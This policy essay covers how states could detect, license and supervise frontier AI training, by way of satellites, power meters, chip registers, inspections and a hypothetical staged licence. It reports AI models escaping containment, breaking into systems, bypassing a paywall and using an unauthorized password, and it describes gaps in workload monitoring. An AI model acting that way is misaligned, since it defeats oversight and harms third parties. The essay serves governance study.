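At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Where they had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, their estimates were 77% to 118% of it. The method can fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside.

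Epoch AI's map of data centers has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 of the largest American sites. In November 2025, these held an estimated 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide by chip manufacturers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map now includes 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power.

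The missing half may not be hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. A government could search more widely, with better satellites and secret intelligence. But Epoch AI has succeeded partly because it can use public permits, and many countries publish fewer of them than the United States does.

The method also works, less precisely, in countries that have not agreed to any inspection. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia AI chips that researchers use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In an image from August 2026, coloured streaks on some cooling fans showed that they were turning, so Epoch AI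 judged that the building was operating.

Satellite images can also expose inaccurate company statements. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two data centres. It was published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that has long studied nuclear sites from above. The developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

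The other case, in Memphis, comes closer to supervision under a licence. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In October 2025, a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 that local authorities had by then approved. Outsiders could check compliance because the permit covered turbines, which stood outdoors where they could count them. FAS found satellite images much better for tracking a site's construction than its operation.

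Detection also depends on a data centre's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect undeclared data centres above about 10 MW, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look increasingly like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

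### How much power does a training run need?

Whether a satellite could find the site of a training run depends on how much compute the run uses. Take 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format common in training, but in a large run it might average 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The run then needs:

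10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the total is about 40 megawatts, well above the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

Current frontier runs are larger. The largest that Epoch AI has estimated is the run for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have published little about later runs. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, but this is speculative. The table applies the same calculation to these figures and to thresholds in existing laws and proposals.

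| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft agreement | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | "Systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Speculative estimate for a 2026 model | 376,000 | 530 MW |

The newest chips do more computation per unit of electricity, so the power figures for recent models are probably somewhat too high. Even so, these runs need sites that other governments can find.

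A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A 10 MW site holds 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, depending on how much of the supporting equipment the 10 MW has to power. Such a site would need roughly 10 to 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government with military motives might accept the delay, or divide the work among several sites, possibly in different countries.

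A much lower threshold would be far harder to enforce by satellite. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft ban begins, could fit in a facility far too small for satellites to detect reliably, which is why the draft relies so much on declaring and consolidating chips. The strictest treaty proposal would therefore require the most intrusive monitoring.

Large sites create a different difficulty, because a government that knows exactly where one is and how much power it draws still cannot tell whether it has hosted one large training run that year, dozens, or none. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run at the efficiency assumed above, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month the size of the one for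 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### What are the chips doing?

Developers use the same kinds of chips to try out ideas, train models and answer users' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half for serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. A developer can change this balance from month to month without altering the data center.

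Outsiders may not even know whose work the chips are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and which customer uses which part of a data centre is often secret. Outsiders may also be unable to distinguish AI from other computing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it unlikely that satellites can tell AI data centres from others. Epoch AI is more optimistic about recognising modern AI sites, though it also draws on permits and company statements. A high electricity bill doesn't prove that a site is running AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling can also use a lot of power for long periods (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

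Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use. In this later stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the chips adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering users, and it can take much of the time. A data centre running reinforcement learning may therefore appear to be mainly serving customers, even when monitored with fairly good instruments.

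More detailed power measurements can still help distinguish training from serving users. In the main phase of training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas requests from users produce a less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole data centre at least twice a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs. It raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a main training run.

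This is promising because an inspector could fit such a meter outside the operator's control. However, the data came entirely from a simulation because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues also stress that the meter detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other repetitive work could trigger it. Their simulated data centre ran training, fine-tuning and ordinary serving, so it is unclear how well the method would handle reinforcement learning. At a licensed site, some training would be legal, and the meter could not easily show whether a particular run was the one the government had approved.

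Instruments closer to the chips can detect more. Kimpson and colleagues summarise two experiments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a sensor on a chip's power cables distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy using readings from the chips themselves. When they deliberately disguised the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. A treaty would have to work under those conditions, against operators with something to hide.

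None of these instruments reveals what the finished model can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Somebody has to test the model, which before release requires access inside the company. Other states may therefore know that a developer has a huge data centre without knowing that it has been using a dangerous model internally for months. They also would not see from above that a thief had copied the weights.

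### Reports and customer records

The simplest remedy is for the licensing state to make developers report large training runs. The EU already requires this. The United States required it for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A licensing authority could manage the number of reports. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. On current trends, there would be around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, far fewer than the roughly 300 space launches in 2025, although the projected total exceeds 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include only publicly announced models, not the many experiments used to develop them.

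A report is only as reliable as the company that makes it, so governments need a second source. Cloud companies can provide one if the law makes them keep customer records, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a rule, the American government cannot know how China is using compute. Customer records would be most useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute. They would add less for Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which can use data centres owned by their own corporate groups, because the company keeping the records would then have the same interests as the developer.

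Records can also reveal implausible claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that says it has used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. Such a claim would give an inspector good reason to ask questions, though it would not prove a violation.

### Registers of chips

Governments could also keep track of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying an AI agreement, and seven included a register of where chips are. Such a register is feasible because so few companies can make the chips and the parts and machines they require. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors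 could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those could still include enough chips for a hidden training run, since 29,000 H100s are enough for the example above. Most of them are probably in ordinary businesses, but a government that wanted certainty could not assume so.

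Chips might also report their own location, so a register would not have to depend only on paperwork. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner could falsify the reports and that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent it. Location checks may become more useful as manufacturers build better security into new chips. Even a perfect register would show only where a chip was, so inspectors would need another way to find out what it was computing.

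### Inspections and verification hardware

Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the register and look for undeclared rooms or equipment. Cameras can show whether anyone moves the chips or tampers with them between visits. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight sets of proposals included on-site inspectors. The licensing state can impose such visits by law. Foreign inspectors need the host state's consent, and that state may worry that they will steal weights, trade secrets or military information.

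*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this conflict between transparency and security as central. It distinguishes what a state can learn on its own, for example from satellites, from what it can learn with the other side's cooperation. On its own, a state can see the broad shape of another country's AI infrastructure, but it cannot reliably learn the details of that country's computations. The report proposes equipment that would let a country prove it is following the rules without revealing everything else.

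One such scheme would install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. A developer could send protected records of its work to the trusted site, which would test them against the treaty's rules and report only the result. Foreign officials would learn whether a run had stayed within its limits without seeing the code or the weights.

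A 2026 conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, develops part of this idea. A device records all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips, converts it into hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the data) and adds the time. An inspector can later ask the developer to show that the work it declared matches the recorded codes. A mismatch would suggest undeclared computing. The paper does not address whether the declared work was lawful, so inspectors would need a further check, such as repeating a sample of the calculations.

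Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computations would not be verifiable if governments adopted them immediately, but would be after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion is more convincing because they made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that militaries will use AI for secret purposes. But the five-year estimate depends on governments paying for the work and letting engineers test it in real data centres. The newer research is encouraging but still mostly at an early stage. Kimpson and colleagues relied on a simulation, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements on a single type of Nvidia chip.

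Concealment would remain possible even with a better system. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. The facility needed for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP falls within that range. The risk is much greater when a government hides its own project than when a company hides one from its government. A company needs chips, a large electricity supply, building permits and staff, and the licensing state can investigate all of these. It can also protect employees who report violations. Other states have much less information if the licensing state helps to conceal the project.

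Governments could start with what they can already check, without waiting for new hardware. In space law, states register the objects they launch, and other states can compare the register with what they track in orbit. An AI treaty could similarly require each state to declare its large AI data centres and the companies that use them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Satellites could help other states notice an undeclared site of that size, but those states would at first have to take the list of companies using each site largely on trust.

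## What would a state authorize, and what would continuing supervision involve?

A government with a list of large data centres and the companies using them would know where to look, but it would still have to decide what needs its permission. That decision is easier for rockets and seabed mining. An American launch licence covers one launch or a series of similar ones. Before granting it, officials review the flight's safety, its payload, and its effects on the environment, national security and foreign policy. They can do this on paper because the company has already settled the rocket, the cargo and the flight path. A seabed exploration contract covers a mapped block of ocean floor, normally for 15 years.

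A frontier model begins as a series of experiments, takes shape over one or more training runs, and keeps changing after customers start to use it. A state could require a licence for the company, the data centre, the training run, the first internal use of a new model, or its release.

### Five things a state could license

| What the state licenses | When the decision comes | What the regulator could know by then | Harms it comes too late for | Nearest counterpart |
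|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Before it does any frontier work | Ownership, finances, security, past conduct | Those from models the company already has | A sponsoring state's vetting of a contractor |
| The data centre | Before construction or first use | Size, power, chips, physical security | Those from models trained at older sites | Licence for a launch site |
| The training run | Shortly before the run starts | Planned compute, data, safeguards, forecast performance | Those from the experiments that led up to it | Seabed exploration contract |
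| Internal use | After most of the training, before staff rely on the model | Measured capabilities and behaviour in tests | Escape or theft during training and testing | Trial of mining equipment at sea |
| Public release | Often after months of internal use | All of the above, plus the record of internal use | Escape, theft and misuse inside the company | Approval for commercial mining |

A company licence suits duties that stay the same from one model to the next, such as guarding weights, reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns. Under seabed law, too, an applicant must first show that it has the money and technical ability to do the work. However, a regulator that approved only the company would have no say over the models the company trained later.

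Data centres are the easiest of the five to find. The United States licenses launch sites separately from rockets, and an AI regulator could similarly license data centres and require them to have guards, meters and customer records. It could not use the licence to control what the chips produce, because the same chips do many kinds of work.

A training run is closer to seabed exploration than to a launch. It resembles a launch in having a start date and a planned amount of compute, but officials reviewing a launch know what the rocket will carry, while nobody knows in advance everything a new model will be able to do. A seabed contractor likewise gets permission to explore without knowing what it will find, and needs a second approval before it can mine. It has priority over other applicants for the same area, but can lose that priority if its performance has been unsatisfactory. A training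 licence would need a rule for adding up compute across runs. Otherwise a developer could divide one large run into several small ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced.

Serious incidents have happened before models were released, though most public debate about licensing concerns release itself. In the summer of 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Even requiring a permit for internal use might not have prevented this, because a regulator would want to see tests of this kind before granting the permit.

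Models can also misbehave during a developer's routine internal work. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, its model Claude bypassed a paywall, without being asked, to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI failures, includes the case in its collection of incidents. The harm was slight because Claude took only aggregate figures, but a licence for public release would not have covered what it did.

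By the time of release, a regulator could have test results and months of records from inside the company. Its decision would therefore be better informed than any earlier one, but it could prevent fewer kinds of harm.

### Why one permit is not enough

Developers can predict fairly well how additional compute will improve a model's ability to predict text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. On 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the result two weeks later, after more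 tests. A state that had licensed the training run before it began would have had to rely on a forecast alone.

A model also changes after its developer has tested it. In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as the company's head of safety systems put it, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that this version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. A licence granted for Astra as OpenAI first tested it would have been a poor guide to how the updated version behaved. American law gives officials 180 days to decide on a space launch licence application, and a frontier developer may produce several new versions of a model in that time.

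Once a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing permission is no use because nobody can recall the copies. The regulator can then only fine the developer, as American officials fined Swarm.

For AI, continuing supervision would be more useful than authorization. In space, authorization matters more because an operator can change little about a satellite after launch. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can alter it, restrict it or switch it off at any time. The state learns most after it grants permission, and with such a developer it can still act on what it learns.

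A licence requires a developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before it continues. Without one, officials who want to stop a company generally have to show that its model is dangerous, which is difficult when nobody yet understands the model. Supervision without licences, as the European Commission practises it, would still work for many purposes, but a state needs to require advance permission for any step it could not reverse, above all the publication of model weights.

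### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what close supervision could uncover came in the autumn of 2026. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, spent more than eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said in October that it had given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

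Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an investigation by METR that took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

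METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

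The estimate is too uncertain for a regulator to write the exact figure into a licence condition, but it still matters for how long a licence should last. If METR is about right, a one-year licence would cover as much progress as two years used to bring.

Readers cannot properly check the conclusion because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. That is a good reason to withhold it from the public, but not from a regulator. Bank supervisors, for example, routinely read confidential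 records that competitors never see.

METR also had no power to insist on a check. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that a public inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

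Even with these limits, access let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what the company knew. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and thought that the public report understated the pace and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

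The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy relies on thresholds of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A similar disagreement arose in May, when METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, although METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. In summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

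A government that relied on Anthropic's published reports would therefore have been right, by METR's account, that the immediate risk was low, but slower to notice how quickly the situation was changing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A subpoena might reveal a great deal, but a licence could make the same data available every month rather than once.

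### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its development, the best recent example of a developer stopping its own work. An internal policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns.

A longer-running problem with the controls around training surfaced on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration error that gave the model limited internet access.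 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 23 October it described how it had resumed with stronger defences.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its training environment so that frontier training takes place offline, and it set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is better for a developer to find such weaknesses in testing than for a model to find them during a real run. The results suggest that a regulator should not accept a written description of containment as proof that it works.

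In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a review before staff use it, and another before release. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

A central system called Control Room can stop any job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research infrastructure, including attempts during reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, so the models don't keep running unsupervised.

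The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring system decides to act, so if nobody notices the problem for a day, the model keeps running for that day too. Control Room also cannot stop a stolen copy on someone else's computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set up these arrangements themselves, without state supervision. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when to resume. Under a licence, it would normally still start the pause itself, because it would be the first to know of a problem, but it would need the regulator's agreement to resume. The company says its pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A developer that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to shorten its next pause.

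Government safety officers at Cape Canaveral have long had the power to halt a flight themselves by destroying a rocket that leaves its planned path, although many rockets now carry equipment that does this automatically. An AI regulator probably should not have its own shutdown control, because hackers could attack it and a government might use it against a service it disliked. The state could instead legally order the developer to shut the service down within a fixed time, and inspectors could test this with unannounced drills.

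### What a public supervisor would need

Supervision would require relatively few staff. METR's investigation of one broad question at one company took about 27 working weeks in total. If a regulator wanted ten investigations of that size each year at each of six developers, it would need about 35 full-time investigators. Keeping two people on duty at all hours to receive incident reports and issue halt orders would take roughly ten more. Security inspectors, lawyers and engineers to run tests might bring the total to a few hundred. These are rough figures, but a large country could easily afford an office of that size.

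Hiring qualified inspectors would be harder. While METR was at Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A regulator would face the same problem constantly, because few people have the necessary skills and the companies it supervised would want to hire them. The regulator would need to pay unusually well for a government office and restrict how soon inspectors could join a company they had inspected.

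Inspectors would also need to be free to test safeguards themselves. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A regulator with a continuing right of access could return to check the fixes.

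Incident reports take comparatively little work, but they should cover more than disasters. California already requires reports of critical safety incidents. A supervisor would learn more from smaller failures, such as an agent using a password it was not meant to have, because they are more common and may reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. The reports should include the original logs so that officials don't have to rely on the company's interpretation of what its model did.

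OpenAI itself has called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Until governments build these institutions, they will have to rely for much of their expertise on organisations such as METR, which can investigate a developer only with its permission.

### A staged licence, from application to release

Take an imaginary developer, Halyard, with all its offices and data centres in one country. The dates and numbers are only illustrative.

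In January, Halyard applies for a company licence. It discloses its owners, its data centres, its security plan and the names of the people who can order a halt. Inspectors visit, start a harmless test job and time how long the staff take to stop it. The licence requires Halyard to report incidents within 24 hours, keep complete logs, admit inspectors who arrive without notice and protect employees who contact the inspectors.

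Two months later, Halyard asks to train a model with up to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its application describes the site and safeguards, and includes a forecast of the model's abilities and a schedule of tests. The regulator cannot know whether the forecast is right, so it approves only the main phase of training and sets several hold points, which in engineering are stages that work cannot pass until an inspector agrees.

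The first hold point comes before reinforcement learning. OpenAI has taken a similar view of its own work, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that making an equally rigorous one for AI would be difficult.

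Later hold points depend on the model's performance. OpenAI has proposed that developers throughout the industry show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A developer can calculate perplexity throughout the main phase of training, so it could give the regulator early warning. But it does not show which dangerous skills a model has, and OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should be. Halyard's licence therefore combines perplexity with direct tests of hacking, biology and the ability to evade monitoring.

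In June, those tests show that the model can break into well-protected systems unaided, a capability Halyard had not forecast, and training stops. The regulator's own evaluators repeat the tests. Two weeks later, they allow the run to continue on condition that Halyard first tightens the security of the weights and lets inspectors attack the training environment.

By August, the model is ready for internal use. The regulator allows 200 employees to use it for 60 days while a monitoring system checks everything it does. The model may write code and analyse results, but it needs a person's approval to start training runs. Each month Halyard gives the regulator data like those METR studied, without redactions, so that officials can see whether the company's research is speeding up.

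Three weeks into this period, an agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter a supplier's server. Halyard halts the job within a minute and reports the intrusion the same day. The regulator suspends internal use of the model but leaves the company licence in place, because Halyard reacted properly. The suspension ends after Halyard explains the cause and inspectors try, without success, to make the agent repeat the intrusion.

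The regulator could suspend any stage of the licence on these grounds:

- Halyard exceeds the compute it declared or moves the work to an undeclared site;
- it conceals an incident, gives false information or refuses access to inspectors;
- someone steals the weights, or the security protecting them fails a test;
- the model proves more capable, or less controllable, than its safeguards allow for.

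In the last case, the rules would have to permit suspension even though Halyard might have done nothing wrong. Seabed law protects the company much more. Under Annex III of the Law of the Sea Convention, the Authority can suspend a contract only for serious, persistent and wilful violations that continue despite warnings, or for defying a binding ruling. Except when it issues an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, it must also give the contractor a chance to exhaust its remedies in court first. For frontier AI, the emergency procedure would have to be the usual one, with the halt first and a quick appeal afterwards. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft US Senate bill would similarly let a company challenge a decision to block its model in federal court.

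In November, the regulator approves release through Halyard's own servers, first to a few thousand customers and then to everyone. The approval applies to one version. Halyard can make small corrections after notifying the regulator, but an updated model that scores much higher on the dangerous-capability tests, or exceeds its instructions more often, has to go back to internal testing.

The following spring, Halyard asks to publish the model's weights. The regulator could not suspend the model once thousands of people had copied it, and some of them would remove its safeguards by retraining it. The regulator therefore treats the request as a new application and tests the model with those safeguards removed.

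## Which state is responsible when a model is trained across borders?

Halyard kept its offices and data centres in one country, so its regulator could reach everything it needed. Few frontier developers do this, and a single model can have links to half a dozen states.

Each link gives a government a different kind of power. The state where a company is incorporated can fine or dissolve it. The state where the company is run can question the engineers and read the test results. The state where the data centre stands can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity. If another company owns the chips, its home state can demand that company's customer records. A court in a country where a server holds the weights can order someone to delete that copy, but not the others. The states where users live can keep the product off their markets. The kind of supervision Halyard went through needs most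 of these powers at once.

### Training abroad and in several places

Developers already plan to use large data centres abroad. Under the Stargate UAE project, announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it with American chips.

Chinese developers have also trained models abroad, partly because American export controls restricted the chips they could buy at home. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres leased from foreign owners. In June of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers and planned to take the finished model home. The company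 had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny there increased, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A rule based on registration would have made Singapore, and later Malaysia, the responsible state, although the people in charge were in China throughout.

Splitting a single training run between distant sites is harder than renting one site abroad. With the usual method, chips need each other's results to continue, so slow connections leave them idle. Google still trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, so that both could be used for the same run.

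Other methods need much less communication. Each site trains a copy of the model alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines in three continents. A standard estimate allows six operations per weight for each fragment of text, and the model processed a trillion fragments:

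6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Grok 4's training run used roughly 8,000 times as much compute, so the smaller run doesn't show that a frontier run could span continents efficiently. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because machines in one country can produce attempts at a problem while machines in another adjust the model's weights.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that better methods would let many data centres effectively act as one. They also pointed out that a ban on large training runs would encourage this, since a developer evading the ban would prefer many small sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Those sites could be in different countries.

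### Several launching states, one registry

Space law does not define the "appropriate" state, and several national laws, based on territory or nationality, can cover the same private mission. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, suggests that governments may have drafted these laws so broadly to protect themselves in case a tribunal later held them responsible.

The treaties define more precisely which links make a state liable for damage. A state can be liable if it launches, procures the launch, or provides the territory or the facility. Different states can fill these roles, and several can share one. Under the 1972 Liability Convention they are jointly and severally liable, so a victim state can claim the whole sum from any one of them. The state that pays can then recover shares from the others, under whatever agreement they made.

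When a space object has several launching states, they must agree which of them will enter it in its national register, and under the Outer Space Treaty that state retains jurisdiction and control over the object. Pedrazzi describes registration as a way of channelling responsibility and liability onto a single state, though it does not release the others.

Governments have also shared the licensing. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches from New Zealand, needs permission from both countries. New Zealand's law lets the responsible minister accept a foreign authorization as meeting some of its conditions, so officials don't have to repeat every check.

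Sea Launch was registered in the Cayman Islands, had American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian shareholders, and launched rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific, outside any state's territory. The United States licensed the launches. American law requires a foreign company to get a licence for a launch from the high seas if Americans hold the controlling interest, unless the United States has agreed that another government has jurisdiction. This rule does three things that Article VI does not: it takes account of who controls a company as well as where it is registered, names a default state, and allows governments to agree on a different one.

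### Who controls a seabed contractor?

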